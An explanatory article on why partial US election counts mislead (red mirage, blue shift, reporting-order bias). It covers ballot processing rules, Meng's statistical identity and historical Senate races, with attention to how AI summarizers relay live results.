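# AI summaries of live data that arrive in a biased order: lessons from election nights

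## How votes are reported and how AI systems relay them

Election officials in the United States publish vote counts in instalments. The first figures usually appear within minutes of the polls closing and the last ones days or weeks later, so the running total in between is a partial count. Early and late ballots often differ, because people who vote by one method, or live in one kind of county, lean differently from the rest, and officials count their ballots at a different time. Reporting-order bias is the gap this creates between the partial count and the final result. Early figures in an epidemic or in the monthly job statistics can have the same flaw. Elections are the best-recorded case, since a full count eventually arrives and anyone can compare the earlier counts with it.

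Many people now follow such data through an AI summarizer, meaning any AI system that turns incoming data or news into prose. Examples include chatbots with web search, AI overviews above search results, and automatic news alerts.

### From the ballot to the official result

Americans vote in person on Election Day, in person at an early-voting site in the weeks before, or by mail, which some states call absentee voting. A voter whose eligibility is in doubt on Election Day gets a provisional ballot, which officials set aside until they have checked the voter's registration. Many voters now cast their ballots before Election Day. The Straits Times' *When will we know who has won the US midterm elections?* (2026) carried a headline putting early votes at a record 48 million for the midterms of November 3, 2026, the congressional elections held halfway through a president's term. Rakich (2026)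 conservatively estimated the total number of ballots at 100 million in *When to expect the results of the 2026 election*, a guide for the news site Votebeat.

A ballot cast in person on Election Day goes through a scanner, into the precinct's total and on to the county, usually the same night. Mail ballots take longer. Officials check the envelope, compare its signature with the one on file, open it and prepare the ballot for the scanner. In most states, they cannot scan it until the polls close, according to Michigan Public (2024). Some states let voters fix ("cure") a missing signature after Election Day. Officials also have to check that the voter has not voted in person. Provisional ballots tend to come last because officials have to investigate each one individually.

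The county posts a total, then updates it as it counts more ballots. The United States has no national body that collects results, and many states do not keep an up-to-date tally of their own, according to WHYY's *AP has declared winners in elections for nearly 180 years*. The Associated Press (AP), a news agency, compiles results nationwide. David Scott, the AP vice president who oversees elections, told Meir before the 2024 election that 4,000 vote count reporters would staff county and town clerks' offices, while another team would gather figures from official websites and electronic feeds.

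Most television networks and digital outlets rely on either AP or its rival, the data firm Decision Desk HQ, for their vote counts, according to the Reuters article *Explainer-How US news organizations will make midterm race calls* (Singh, 2026). Singh does not list Edison Research, a polling company that supplied a group of networks with vote counts in earlier elections, among the main providers for 2026.

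News organisations declare winners long before the count is complete. These declarations, known as race calls, have no legal force. AP calls a race only when it sees no way for the trailing candidates to catch up. Fox News and CBS News make their own projections, which estimate the final result by modelling the outstanding vote (the ballots cast but not yet in the reported total). Singh reported that their projections combine AP's count with exit polls, early-vote totals and their own statistical models.

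The result becomes legally official when it is certified, after officials have checked the ballots. Counties or cities sign off on their totals and the state certifies the federal races, which typically takes weeks, and a close margin can lead to a recount along the way. Even unofficial results can be slow. In 2022, AP called control of the House of Representatives eight days after the election. Alaska can take longer still because voters there rank the candidates. If nobody wins a majority of first choices, officials eliminate the candidate with the fewest votes and transfer those ballots to each voter's next choice. In 2026, they could not start these transfers until November 18, when the last mail ballots were due.

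### Why the order differs from place to place

State law largely determines which votes the public sees first, and the most important rule is probably when officials may start processing mail ballots. In 2024, Michigan Public counted 43 states that allow processing before Election Day. According to Ballotpedia, Vermont lets officials start 45 days ahead, while six states make them wait until Election Day. Movement Advancement Project's *Efficient Absentee/Mail Ballot Processing* describes early processing as steps, such as checking signatures and opening envelopes, that make the later count faster. No results are released at this stage. A county that starts weeks ahead can have its mail vote ready for one of the first releases of the night, while a county without that head start reports its mail ballots after other ballots.

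The order of counting can affect which party leads early because Democrats and Republicans have tended to vote in different ways. Chandler and Rodriguez (2026), in *The 'blue shift' and 'red mirage' in election results, explained*, an article from the advocacy group Protect Democracy, note that in recent years Democrats have been more likely to vote by mail, and in the past more likely to cast provisional ballots, while Republicans have been more likely to vote in person. Where officials count the Election Day vote first, this produces a red mirage, an early Republican lead that shrinks or disappears as the other ballots are counted. The accompanying movement of the total toward Democrats is called the blue shift. Where the mail vote is reported first, the same voting habits produce a blue mirage, an early Democratic lead that fades. Chandler and Rodriguez add that the partisan split between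 voting methods may not last, so an AI summarizer can't rely on a rule that late votes are Democratic.

Arrival deadlines matter too, and the Supreme Court settled them for 2026 only in June. In *Watson v. Republican National Committee*, the Republican side argued that federal law requires ballots to reach officials by Election Day. The Court disagreed, five to four. According to Ohio State University's *U.S. Supreme Court Upholds Mississippi Law Permitting Counting of Mail-In Ballots* (2026), Justice Barrett's majority opinion held that the statutes require voters to make their choice by that day but set no deadline for receipt. Mississippi could therefore keep counting ballots that were postmarked on time and arrived up to five days after Election Day.

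According to Movement Advancement Project's *Mail Ballot Receipt Deadlines*, in July 2026 five states required mail ballots to arrive before Election Day, 31 required them by Election Day, and 14 states plus the District of Columbia accepted them afterwards. (The Straits Times wrote of fifteen states, presumably counting the District.) The length of the grace period varies. California allows seven days, and Alaska allowed ten in 2024, with no change listed by May 2026 in U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Mail Ballot Deadlines 2014 to 2024* (2026). A grace period delays the count and also makes the outstanding vote on election night an estimate, because nobody knows exactly how many ballots are still in the post.

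States also differ in when they let officials publish results. Arizona and Idaho make them wait an hour after the polls close. Alabama, Alaska, Oregon and South Dakota typically release nothing until all counties have voted. Kentucky and Indiana straddle two time zones, and their eastern counties start reporting while people in the western ones are still voting, so the first "statewide" figures cover only eastern counties.

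Size has a similar effect within a state. A rural county with four thousand ballots can finish counting by mid-evening, while a city with half a million is still opening envelopes. Staff and machines also matter, so a well-equipped large county may finish before a small one. But a partial count made up of small places that finished early will usually overrepresent the state's rural voters.

The order in which states count their votes is largely predictable. Using AP's record of the 2024 count, Rakich found that Florida counted quickly, while California still had a large share of its ballots outstanding at midday on Wednesday. Rakich also observed that fast and slow states tend to stay that way from one election to the next. In 2022, half of California's votes were counted after Election Day, according to ABC News' *When will we know who controls Congress?* (2026). Changes in law can disrupt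 the pattern, so predictions based on past results need to be checked against this year's rules.

### Where an AI summarizer gets its numbers

A language model's training ends well before the election it is asked about, so it has to get the results from an outside source when the user asks. Most chatbots search the web, retrieve pages or fragments of pages, and write an answer from them. The answer can't be more current than the page it comes from, and a page's text can be older than its date suggests. The Straits Times article, for example, is marked as last updated at the equivalent of 9:55 p.m. in New York on election night, but its text still describes the first polls as "scheduled to close" at 6 p.m. The AI-generated summary at the top of the article sensibly keeps the warning about a misleading early "mirage", but it has no news from after 6 p.m.

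Search also brings in weak sources. In the Washington Post article *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) traced one of ChatGPT's errors, a wrong congressional district for Burke County, Georgia, to a website that labels much of its content as AI-generated and whose owner called it "a small beta site". Google's AI Mode listed a Maryland congressman as running for re-election, although he had announced his retirement in January. These errors involved facts that stay the same for months, whereas a vote total may be out of date in ten minutes.

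Another route is a licensed data feed, which delivers the count as labelled fields instead of prose. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced AP's live counts for ChatGPT, and Amazon told Schaul and Duncan that it designs Alexa to draw on established sources, including AP, for election answers. A feed removes most doubt about where a number came from, but it cannot make a county report more often. If a county posts its last batch of the night at 10:40 p.m., the "live" figure at 7:40 a.m. is nine hours old.

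Some systems can also read social media posts, as Grok does on X. Posts may be the quickest source, particularly when a local reporter is in the clerk's office, but they also give the least context. A screenshot of a tally doesn't show when it was taken, where the numbers came from or how much of the vote they cover, and people keep sharing it after the count has changed.

Omitting the share of votes counted does more damage to a summary than omitting any other field. On the morning of November 4, ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) showed the Democrat, Jackson, leading the Republican incumbent, Collins, by 342,661 votes to 293,629 in the Maine Senate race, with "Expected Vote Reporting: 86%". In a two-candidate race, that implies roughly 104,000 ballots were outstanding, and Collins would have needed about 74% of them to draw level. If the same tallies had stood at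 50% reporting, 54% of the remaining ballots would have been enough. A summary that gives only "Jackson leads 54 to 46" does not let readers tell these situations apart.

Even the 86% is an estimate, since it rests on a guess at total turnout. The display also didn't show whether the missing ballots were mail ballots or Election Day ballots, or which towns they came from, and whether 74% was out of reach or only unlikely depended on both. The page's two update times, 9:19 a.m. for the results and 6:58 a.m. for a live blog, were also easy to confuse. Search tools often pass pages to a model as plain text, and in a plain-text copy both times run together with the tallies in one long string.

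### How many people ask

Estimates of how many Americans use AI for election information range from 8% to about 40%. In a National Conference on Citizenship survey that Schaul and Duncan cited, 2 in 5 people said they had used AI to look up election information. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reported that 8% of adults were using chatbots for that purpose, based on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 people between October 12 and 18.

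Differences in the questions probably explain much of the gap between the two figures. Pew asked about chatbots and the 2026 elections. The other question asked about "AI", which respondents could take to include search overviews, and counted anyone who had ever looked something up. Pew's figure is the better measure of chatbot use in the current election, and 8% of adults is still around 20 million people. Fingerlakes1.com's *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that use was 11% among adults under 50 and 4% among older adults. Of the 427 respondents who used chatbots this way, 71% (±5.7 points) did so to check things they had heard or read elsewhere.

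General use of chatbots is much wider. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, an NPR report (McQue, 2026), draws on an earlier Pew survey in which about half of adults used chatbots. Work and searching for information were among the most common uses (Pew Research Center, 2026). So many people already ask chatbots for information, whether or not they think of it as getting election information.

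Readers can also encounter AI answers in search results without opening a chatbot. AP-NORC Center's *New AP-NORC, USAFacts study finds Americans' trust in government information has declined* (2026) reports that 11% of adults use chatbots daily, up from 6% in 2024, and 15% use AI-powered search results daily, up from 7%. caucusai's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports that 15% of 1,892 registered voters polled in May planned to seek political information from chatbots, and that a much larger group was likely to encounter AI answers through ordinary searches.

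None of these surveys measures what people did on election night. Pew's interviews ended sixteen days before there were any results. But someone might ask at 10 p.m. who is winning a state that reports its mail ballots last. The summarizer has an accurate partial count. It also has the state's rules and past election results, which together give good reason to expect the remaining ballots to favor the trailing candidate. Giving the leader's name and percentage would be correct but could leave the reader expecting the wrong winner. What should a system say when the early count probably doesn't represent the whole?

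## Why more data does not cure a biased order

Officials don't draw ballots at random, so an early count does not necessarily become steadily more reliable as it grows, even though it looks like a small version of the final one. An invented election with round numbers shows how much the order matters.

### One election, counted two ways

One million people vote. Of these, 600,000 vote in person on Election Day and prefer the Republican by 56% to 44%. The other 400,000 vote by mail and prefer the Democrat by 65% to 35%. The Democrat therefore receives 264,000 votes from the first group and 260,000 from the second, and wins by 52.4% to 47.6%.

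Suppose officials count the Election Day ballots first. With 60% of the vote in, the Republican leads by 12 points, or 72,000 votes. The lead shrinks as mail ballots come in, but the Republican stays ahead until officials have counted 84% of all ballots. If they count the mail ballots first instead, the Democrat leads by 30 points with 40% of the vote in, and the lead falls to 4.8 points by the end of the count. The first order produces a red mirage and the second a blue one, though the blue mirage correctly shows the Democrat ahead.

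Reporting-order bias is the partial share minus the final share, to the extent that the gap comes from a systematic difference between early and late ballots. For the Democrat it is 44 − 52.4 = −8.4 points in the first order and 65 − 52.4 = +12.6 points in the second. (The error in the lead is twice as large, since every point one candidate loses goes to the other.) The final share is a weighted average of the counted and the outstanding ballots, so the gap can also be written as:

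partial share − final share = fraction outstanding × (share among counted ballots − share among outstanding ballots)

If a candidate has 44% of the counted Election Day vote and will win 65% of the outstanding ballots, which make up 40% of the total, the bias in the partial count is 0.4 × (44 − 65) = −8.4 points. It is large only when many ballots are outstanding and they differ substantially from the counted ones. A county with half its vote missing may still have an accurate partial count if the other half votes the same way.

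### Errors that look similar

If a clerk types 8,100 instead of 1,800, correcting the figure removes the error. In the invented election, every published figure is right throughout the count, so anyone who checked a summary against the county's website would find nothing to correct.

When a candidate's share rises between two opinion polls, some people may have changed their minds. Once voting ends, nobody can change a vote, so the Democrat's overnight rise from 44% to 52.4% reflects only the order in which officials counted the ballots, not a gain in support.

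An early vote count, like a poll, can be very large and still not represent the electorate. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, recounts that in 1936 the magazine *Literary Digest* failed to predict Roosevelt's victory over Landon despite having nearly 2.5 million responses, while Gallup predicted it correctly with a small representative sample. People who don't answer a poll never enter its data, but outstanding ballots are eventually counted, so reporting-order bias disappears once the count is complete.

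### What the margin of error leaves out

The margin of error measures only sampling error, which is the chance variation in a random selection. For a share p among n random ballots, the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 0.13 percentage points for 600,000 ballots.

Anyone who applied this formula to the Election Day count would put the Republican at 56%, plus or minus 0.13 percentage points, and be almost certain of the wrong winner. The Republican's final share is 47.6%, so the error is more than sixty times the stated margin.

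The table shows the count from early on, assuming that officials count the Election Day ballots first and then the mail ballots, each group in random order.

| Ballots counted | Republican share | Margin of error from the formula | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 (6%) | 56.0% | ±0.40 points | +8.4 points |
| 600,000 (60%) | 56.0% | ±0.13 points | +8.4 points |
| 800,000 (80%) | 50.8% | ±0.11 points | +3.2 points |
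| 950,000 (95%) | 48.3% | ±0.10 points | +0.7 points |

The second row has ten times as much data as the first and the same error, but its stated margin is about two thirds smaller. Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, named this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." The error starts to fall only when the other kind of ballot arrives. Even at 95%, when the right candidate is ahead, the error is more than six times the margin. An AI summarizer that treats "60% reporting" as a measure of reliability would make the same mistake as someone using the formula.

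Texas made this mistake before the Supreme Court in December 2020, when it tried to overturn the presidential results in four other states. It claimed that, given Donald Trump's lead at 3 a.m., Joe Biden had less than a one in a quadrillion chance of winning them. For Georgia, the state's expert compared the ballots counted before and after that hour and reported a Z-score of 1,891, meaning a gap of 1,891 standard errors. *A Misuse of Statistical Reasoning* (2022) explains that the test assumes both batches are random samples, which they plainly weren't, since mail ballots leaned Democratic and officials counted many of them late. Even a batch containing nearly every ballot in a state may not be a random sample, so the expert was wrong to argue that the counted shares, which ranged from 69% in Michigan to 95% in Georgia, were "large enough to expect comparable percentages".

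The same kind of test gives a Z-score of about 206 for the invented election, in which nobody cheated. A score that large is good evidence that early and late ballots differ, but it doesn't help decide whether there was fraud, because an honest count in a biased order can produce it too. Evidence of fraud would have to come from somewhere else, such as ballots with no matching voter.

To tell whether the order misled a forecast or the race was simply close, an analyst can shuffle the batches afterwards and run the forecast again. Deb, Roy and Das (2021), in *Modeling a sequence of multinomial data with randomly varying probabilities*, did this with the 2020 state election in Bihar, India, where officials publish the count in rounds. Their model assumes that the parties' shares vary randomly from round to round, so later rounds should resemble earlier ones on average. The model could call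 a seat once half the votes were in, if it gave the leader at least a 99.5% chance of winning and predicted a large enough margin.

The model called 227 of the 243 seats correctly and 14 wrongly, and made no call in two. One wrong call was in Baisi, where the model picked the losing side with nearly 55% of the votes counted, although the final margin was a comfortable 16,312 votes. When Deb and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the same rounds, the model called Baisi correctly 99.97% of the time. The model also called Hilsa wrongly, but the final margin there was 13 votes, and the shuffled counts mostly led to no call, as one would expect in a near tie. So the order seems to have caused the error in Baisi but not necessarily the one in Hilsa. Deb and colleagues shuffled only four seats, and 13 of the 14 wrong calls came in seats with margins below 10,000 votes, so the order may not explain many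 of the others. The model's overall success rate of 93% also suggests that assuming a random order often does little harm. But the rounds counted so far may give no sign of which seats have a misleading order.

### Meng's identity

Meng's paper contains an exact formula for the error of a partial count:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of ballots counted, and σ is the standard deviation of vote choice across all ballots, which is close to 0.5 in any competitive two-candidate race. The remaining term, ρ, is the correlation between whether a ballot has been counted so far and whether it is for the candidate in question. Meng calls it the data defect correlation. It is zero if the counted and outstanding ballots split the same way, positive if the candidate's votes tend to be counted early, and negative if they tend to be counted late.

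The derivation is short. Give each ballot two numbers: R, which is 1 if officials have counted it and 0 if not, and G, which is 1 if it is for the Democrat and 0 if not. The Democrat's share so far is the average of R × G divided by the average of R, which is f. Subtract the Democrat's final share, the average of G, and what remains is the covariance of R and G divided by f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f then gives the formula. No step assumes that anything is random, so the identity holds for every count in any order, as long as the recorded votes are correct. (A data-entry error falls outside it.)

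Once the Election Day vote is counted in the invented election, the average of R × G is 0.264. If timing and vote were unrelated, it would be 0.6 × 0.524 = 0.3144. The difference, −0.0504, is the covariance, and dividing it by 0.6 gives the same error as before, −0.084, or −8.4 points. The correlation is −0.21, because officials have by then counted 71% of the Republican's votes but only 50% of the Democrat's.

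The three factors are therefore −0.21, 0.82 and 0.50. The last one hardly changes, and the middle one falls slowly, from 1 when half the ballots are in to 0.5 at 80% and 0.23 at 95%. A random sample of 600,000 ballots would be more than enough for an accurate estimate. Here they offer little protection against the biased order, because the number of ballots counted enters the formula only as a fraction of the total, and 600,000 is 60% of this election.

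Random sampling works because it keeps the correlation tiny. With a million ballots, it would typically be about 0.001, and the correlation in the invented election is about 206 times larger. The Z-score from the fraud test is also about 206 because, as Meng shows, the error measured in the standard errors of a random sample equals ρ × √(N − 1), where N is the total number of ballots. A state with ten million voters and the same percentages would have the same early lead and the same bias, but a Z-score of about 651. Odds like "one in a quadrillion" therefore partly reflect how many people live in the state.

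Meng also converts the error into an effective sample size, the number of randomly drawn ballots that would typically estimate the final percentage with an equally large error. It is approximately f ÷ ((1 − f) × ρ²). For the 600,000 ballots in the Election Day count, this is 1.5 ÷ 0.0424, or about 35. The effective sample size was also about 35 after the first 60,000 ballots. It rises to about 250 when 80% of the ballots are counted and to about 5,700 at 95%.

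If officials count the mail first, the correlation is the same size but has the opposite sign. The fraction of ballots counted, f, is only 0.4, so the effective sample size drops to about 16.

These figures apply to someone who reads the partial count as an estimate of the final result. An analyst who knows that all 600,000 are Election Day ballots has learned how that entire group voted and only has to estimate the other 400,000. Most of the apparent loss of information comes from ignoring which type of ballot has been counted.

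A much smaller correlation can do similar damage in polls, because a poll reaches so few voters. For the 2016 election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Trump and reporting it in a large survey. At that level, responses from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be as accurate as a random sample of 400. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, repeated the analysis on a 2024 survey of 60,000 people, before its final weighting, and found a correlation of −0.0030 after adjusting for turnout. Meng's comparable figure for 2016 was −0.0045. The state samples in the 2024 survey ranged from 85 to 4,222 respondents, but each was only as accurate as a random sample of 12 to 22 people, and the largest were scarcely more accurate than the smallest.

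### What the counted ballots cannot reveal

The identity can explain an error afterwards, but nobody can use it to correct the count on election night, because the correlation depends on ballots that haven't been counted yet. Meng points out that this has to be so, because if the counted ballots alone were enough to calculate the correlation, they would also be enough to calculate the error, and a biased sample could be corrected from its own data.

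A second invented election has the same 600,000 Election Day ballots, but its mail vote favors the Democrat by only 55% to 45%. This time the Republican wins, 51.6% to 48.4%. With 60% of the vote in, the two elections have identical tallies, so no analysis of those tallies can distinguish one election from the other.

Statisticians call this problem "missing not at random", which means that the chance that a value is absent depends on the value itself, even after accounting for all the observed data. *Analyses using multiple imputation need to consider missing data in auxiliary variables*, a medical statistics article, contrasts this with data missing completely at random, where absence is unrelated to anything, and data missing at random, where the observed data account for any link between a value and its absence. The term "missing at random" is confusing because such data can be missing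 in a very lopsided way.

Whether the uncounted votes in an election are missing at random depends on what the analyst knows. In the invented election, half of the Democrat's votes are outstanding but only 29% of the Republican's, so for someone who has only the running total, the data are missing not at random. For someone who also knows each ballot's type, they are missing at random, because a mail ballot is equally likely to be outstanding whichever candidate it is for. *The use of complete-case and multiple imputation-based analyses in molecular epidemiology studies* notes more generally that one strong auxiliary variable, meaning an extra piece of information about each unit, can make it reasonable to assume that data are missing at random. In a real election, the mail ballots that arrive last may come from different people than those that arrive three weeks early, in which case adjusting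 for ballot type removes only part of the bias.

*AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) restates a standard result that requires no assumptions about the missing data. Filling in every missing value with the lowest possible figure, then with the highest, gives two results, and the true value lies between them. For a vote share, the width of that range equals the fraction missing. With 60% of the ballots counted, the Democrat's final share is certain to lie between 26.4% and 66.4%, but a range that wide is nearly useless. In the invented election, the range would not show who had won until about 96% of the ballots were counted.

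Outside information can greatly narrow the range. Chen and colleagues studied customer-service ratings, where many customers leave no score but the company still has a transcript of the conversation. In experiments built on real dialogues, using language models to assess the transcripts made the ranges about 89% narrower. The assessments don't have to be accurate, but among customers with the same true rating, they must be unrelated to whether the customer left a score. In an election, the closest equivalent to the transcript is probably the party registration of people who have returned mail ballots, in states that record it.

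Past elections are the other main source. Meng suggests that past values of the correlation can help with the next election because the correlation reflects how people behave. Chooi tested this by using the 2016 correlation to correct the raw 2024 survey, and the typical error in the estimates of Trump's state vote shares fell from 13 points to 5. Chooi says this worked largely because the correlations were similar in the two years, and warns that the next one may differ. Using past elections to correct a partial count carries the same risk.

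*Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of using such information. One is to give more weight to the kinds of units that are underrepresented so far. If officials had counted a typical 40,000 of the 400,000 mail ballots, each could stand for ten, and the corrected total would be exactly right. If they had counted no mail ballots, there would be nothing to weight. The other way is to predict the missing units from a model, which works only if the relationships in the model also hold for those units. American television networks were already combining early returns with past county results in the 1960s. *Bayesian Models and Methods in Public Policy and Government Settings* (2011) describes how a team of statisticians also checked where in the state the early returns had come from, looking for anomalies.

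For anyone without a model, the outstanding vote is easier to think about than the correlation. The Democrat has 264,000 votes and needs 236,000 of the remaining 400,000, or 59%, to draw level. This is equivalent to a correlation of about −0.15. Past results, registration figures and the first batch of mail ballots can all help show whether mail voters are likely to give the Democrat that share. If Democrats won the mail vote 65 to 35 last time, and the rules and voting habits haven't changed much, the Republican who is 12 points ahead will probably lose.

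## How far early vote totals have misled

In every national election since 2018, the House and Senate votes counted by 9 p.m. Eastern time were 4 to 9 percentage points more Republican than the final result. Pantazi (2026), in *Why early midterm results can be misleading*, calculated this for the news site Axios from AP and Edison Research vote counts. The points are probably differences in the margin between the parties, since the article's charts plot the Republican share minus the Democratic share.

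A map in the same article seems to point the other way. In 19 states, including Pennsylvania, Arizona, Florida and Texas, the early count was more Democratic than the final one in every election from 2020 to 2024. In nine states, including Virginia, Indiana and Tennessee, it was more Republican every time. Another 13, including Michigan, Wisconsin and North Carolina, had no consistent tilt. (The three groups add up to 41, so some states have no classification.)

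### How blue early counts add up to a red one

Both findings can be true because the national figure depends on which states have reported, while a state's figure depends on which of its ballots officials have counted. A state that reports its mail ballots first can overstate the Democratic share early on. The early national total gives too much weight to the states that count fastest, several of which lean Republican.

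Florida has the largest effect on early national totals. According to WHYY's *Want to follow election results like a pro?*, its results start arriving at 7 p.m. Eastern, an hour before its last polls close. At 9 p.m. on election night in 2022, Florida accounted for 40% of the Senate votes counted nationwide. Its early count is usually a little more Democratic than its final result, but the state is Republican enough that its votes still pull the national total to the right.

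In a hypothetical election, two states have a million voters each. The first finishes 56% Republican and the second 44%, so the parties tie overall. By 9 p.m. the first state has counted 80% of its votes, with Republicans at 55%, and the second has counted 20%, with Republicans at 41%. Both partial counts understate the Republican share, the first by one point and the second by three. Yet the combined count puts Republicans at 52.2%, a lead of 4.4 points in a tied election.

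The number of seats won can mislead in the same way, even if every race call is correct. In all four elections from 2018 to 2024, news organisations had called more House races for Republicans than for Democrats by 11 p.m., although Democrats won the House in two of those years. At 6 a.m. on Wednesday, the national House vote count was still 2 to 3 points more Republican than the final count, largely because California, Washington and Oregon count for days.

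### When is "early"?

Pantazi measures the national tilt at 9 p.m., but the caption of the state map gives no hour. Pennsylvania's place among the 19 states suggests that "early" on the map means the first part of the evening. In 2020, only the first reports from Pennsylvania were bluer than the final result. Donald Trump still led there a full day after the polls closed, so by then the count was redder than the final result.

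*Blue Shift, Red Shift?* (Stewart, 2024), by Charles Stewart, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports that Joe Biden's share of the 2020 vote started above its final level in 31 states and then dropped below it. If the first 10% of ballots are left out, Biden's share grew in only 13 states between the close of polls and midnight on Wednesday. Most states therefore moved toward Trump during the period that people remember for its blue shift.

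The direction of the early national bias can even depend on how time is measured. Curiel, Stewart and Williams (2021), in *One Shift, Two Shifts, Red Shift, Blue Shift*, collected the 2020 returns from the New York Times website about every 20 minutes and aligned the states by hours since each one's polls closed. Biden's share of the two-party vote was roughly four points above its final value after one hour, about right after two, and 0.91 points too low after six. It then climbed slowly until the end.

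Television viewers didn't see that sequence, because polls in California close hours after polls in Florida. Timing each state's count from when its own polls closed removes much of the head start that Pantazi found for fast, right-leaning states, but the effect of counting mail ballots first remains. The two analyses also cover different contests, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Even so, a statement such as "early returns favor Republicans" has no definite meaning without a place and a time.

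A count can also overshoot the final result. In Nevada in 2020, Biden had 52.4% of the two-party vote four hours after the polls closed, with 74% of ballots counted. Four hours later, with 85% counted, he had 50.3%. His final share was 51.2%, according to Curiel, Stewart and Williams (2021), in *The Blue Shift in the 2020 Election*. Biden's later gain came mainly from Clark County, which includes Las Vegas.

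### Three Senate races

In Michigan's 2024 Senate race, the Democrat Elissa Slotkin led the Republican Mike Rogers by 13 points at 9 p.m. Eastern. By midnight she trailed by 3, but she then retook the lead and won by less than half a point. An AI summarizer that picked the current leader to win would have been right at 9 p.m., when the lead was far larger than the final margin, and wrong at midnight, when far more votes had been counted.

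Michigan had counted 46% of its presidential vote by midnight. If the Senate count was at about the same stage, the remaining ballots favored Slotkin by roughly 3 points, a small margin but enough to change the winner. The first swing probably reflects mail and early ballots that officials had processed in advance, followed by Election Day votes.

Michigan's 2020 count shows how much the rules for processing ballots matter. Officials had only ten hours on the Monday before the election to start processing mail ballots. Three hours after the polls closed, Wayne County, which contains Detroit, had reported almost no votes. At midnight, with half the state's votes in, Biden had 44.7% and needed 55.1% of the rest. By about 6 a.m. he had 47.7% but needed 59.3% of the rest, because far fewer ballots remained. At that point, a summary could accurately have described him as catching up or as facing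 a harder task, and by 9 a.m. he had passed 50%.

In Michigan, the 2020 presidential margin moved more than 12 points toward Biden between midnight and Wednesday evening. In the 2024 Senate race, the margin moved only about 3 points after midnight. The smaller shift is consistent with Stewart's expectation that the state's new processing rules would dampen it, although Republicans had also taken up early voting by then. About half the vote had been counted at midnight in both years, but the mix of ballots counted by then was much closer to the final mix in 2024.

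At 9 p.m. on election night in 2024, with half the votes counted in Ohio's Senate race, the Democratic senator Sherrod Brown was tied with the Republican Bernie Moreno. Moreno won by 4 points, so the second half of the vote must have favored him by about 8. The false impression can't have lasted long, since Ohio had counted more than 85% of its presidential vote by 11 p.m. But anyone who saw the tie and expected a red mirage, in which later votes favor Democrats, would have concluded that Brown was about to pull ahead.

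In Alaska in 2020, the Republican senator Dan Sullivan led by 28 points at 6 a.m. Eastern, with 37% of the vote counted, and won by 13. His early lead was more than twice his final margin because the outstanding ballots, nearly two-thirds of the total, favored him by only about 4 points.

Alaska's procedures explain most of this. Before officials could count the mail ballots, they had to check all of them against the lists of people who had voted in person. According to Curiel and colleagues, this delayed the mail count until ten days after the election. In that year's presidential race, Alaska counted more ballots after Thursday morning than before, and Biden's two-party share rose by 10.3 points.

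The table adds Pantazi's other examples. All times are Eastern.

| Senate race | Early count | Final result | Later movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan 2024 | 9 p.m.: Democrat ahead by 13 | Democrat by under 0.5 | About 13 points toward the Republican |
| Michigan 2024 | Midnight: Republican ahead by 3 | Democrat by under 0.5 | About 3 points away from the Republican |
| Ohio 2024 | 9 p.m., half counted: tied | Republican by 4 | 4 points toward the Republican |
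| Nebraska 2024 | 11 p.m., half counted: independent ahead | Republican by 7 | More than 7 points toward the Republican |
| Texas 2018 | 9 p.m., nearly half counted: Democrat ahead | Republican by 3 | More than 3 points toward the Republican |
| Kansas 2020 | 9 p.m.: Republican behind by 8 | Republican by 10 or more | At least 18 points toward the Republican |
| Maine 2020 | 11 p.m., 16% counted: Republican ahead by 18 | Republican by 9 | 9 points away from the Republican |
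| Alaska 2020 | 6 a.m., 37% counted: Republican ahead by 28 | Republican by 13 | 15 points away from the Republican |

Pantazi uses these races to illustrate how different states tilt, so the examples can't show how often early leads fail. In the 2020 presidential election, the candidate who led four hours after the polls closed won in 45 of 51 contests (the 50 states and the District of Columbia). The candidate who led after eight hours won in 48. Many of those contests were never in doubt, and early leads mislead about the winner mostly in close races, which are the ones people ask about.

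### California's long count

In California, the early count can be misleading for weeks. *Why California's early returns favoring the GOP can be a 'red mirage'* (Sabalow, 2026), an article for the nonprofit news site CalMatters, describes a shift toward Democrats in close races after almost every major election. In 2018, four Republican House candidates appeared to be ahead on election night but lost once officials had counted every vote. In the Los Angeles mayoral primary of June 2026, Spencer Pratt, a Republican and former reality television star, led Nithya Raman, a progressive city council member, in early returns, but Raman later overtook him.

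Sabalow attributes California's red mirage to partisan voting habits and a slow count, which fits the popular account well. California is a poor model for Ohio, where early totals overstate support for Democrats, and only for a few hours.

County totals can't show which voters are behind a shift. *Why Do Election Results Change after Election Day?* (Li, Hyun and Alvarez, 2022) compares successive vote counts from each precinct in Orange County, California, with the political and demographic make-up of the precinct's residents. It also uses a large survey of voters taken after the election. A forecaster could use this kind of evidence to judge whether the last mail ballots will resemble the first.

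### What researchers mean by the blue shift

The term "blue shift" comes from Edward Foley's *A Big Blue Shift* (2013). Foley, a law professor at Ohio State University, wanted to know how large a lead has to be before lawyers stop fighting over it. He saw that the votes added after election night had come to favor Democrats, which they had not done historically, and worried that this would give the two parties different reasons to contest a count. He linked the change to the provisional and absentee ballots that followed the federal Help America Vote Act of 2002.

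*Explaining the Blue Shift in Election Canvassing* (Foley and Stewart, 2020) traced "overtime votes", those counted after election night, in presidential elections from 1948 to 2016. The Democratic-leaning overtime vote began to grow persistently with the 2004 election, and states with more mail and provisional ballots tended to have more votes left to count.

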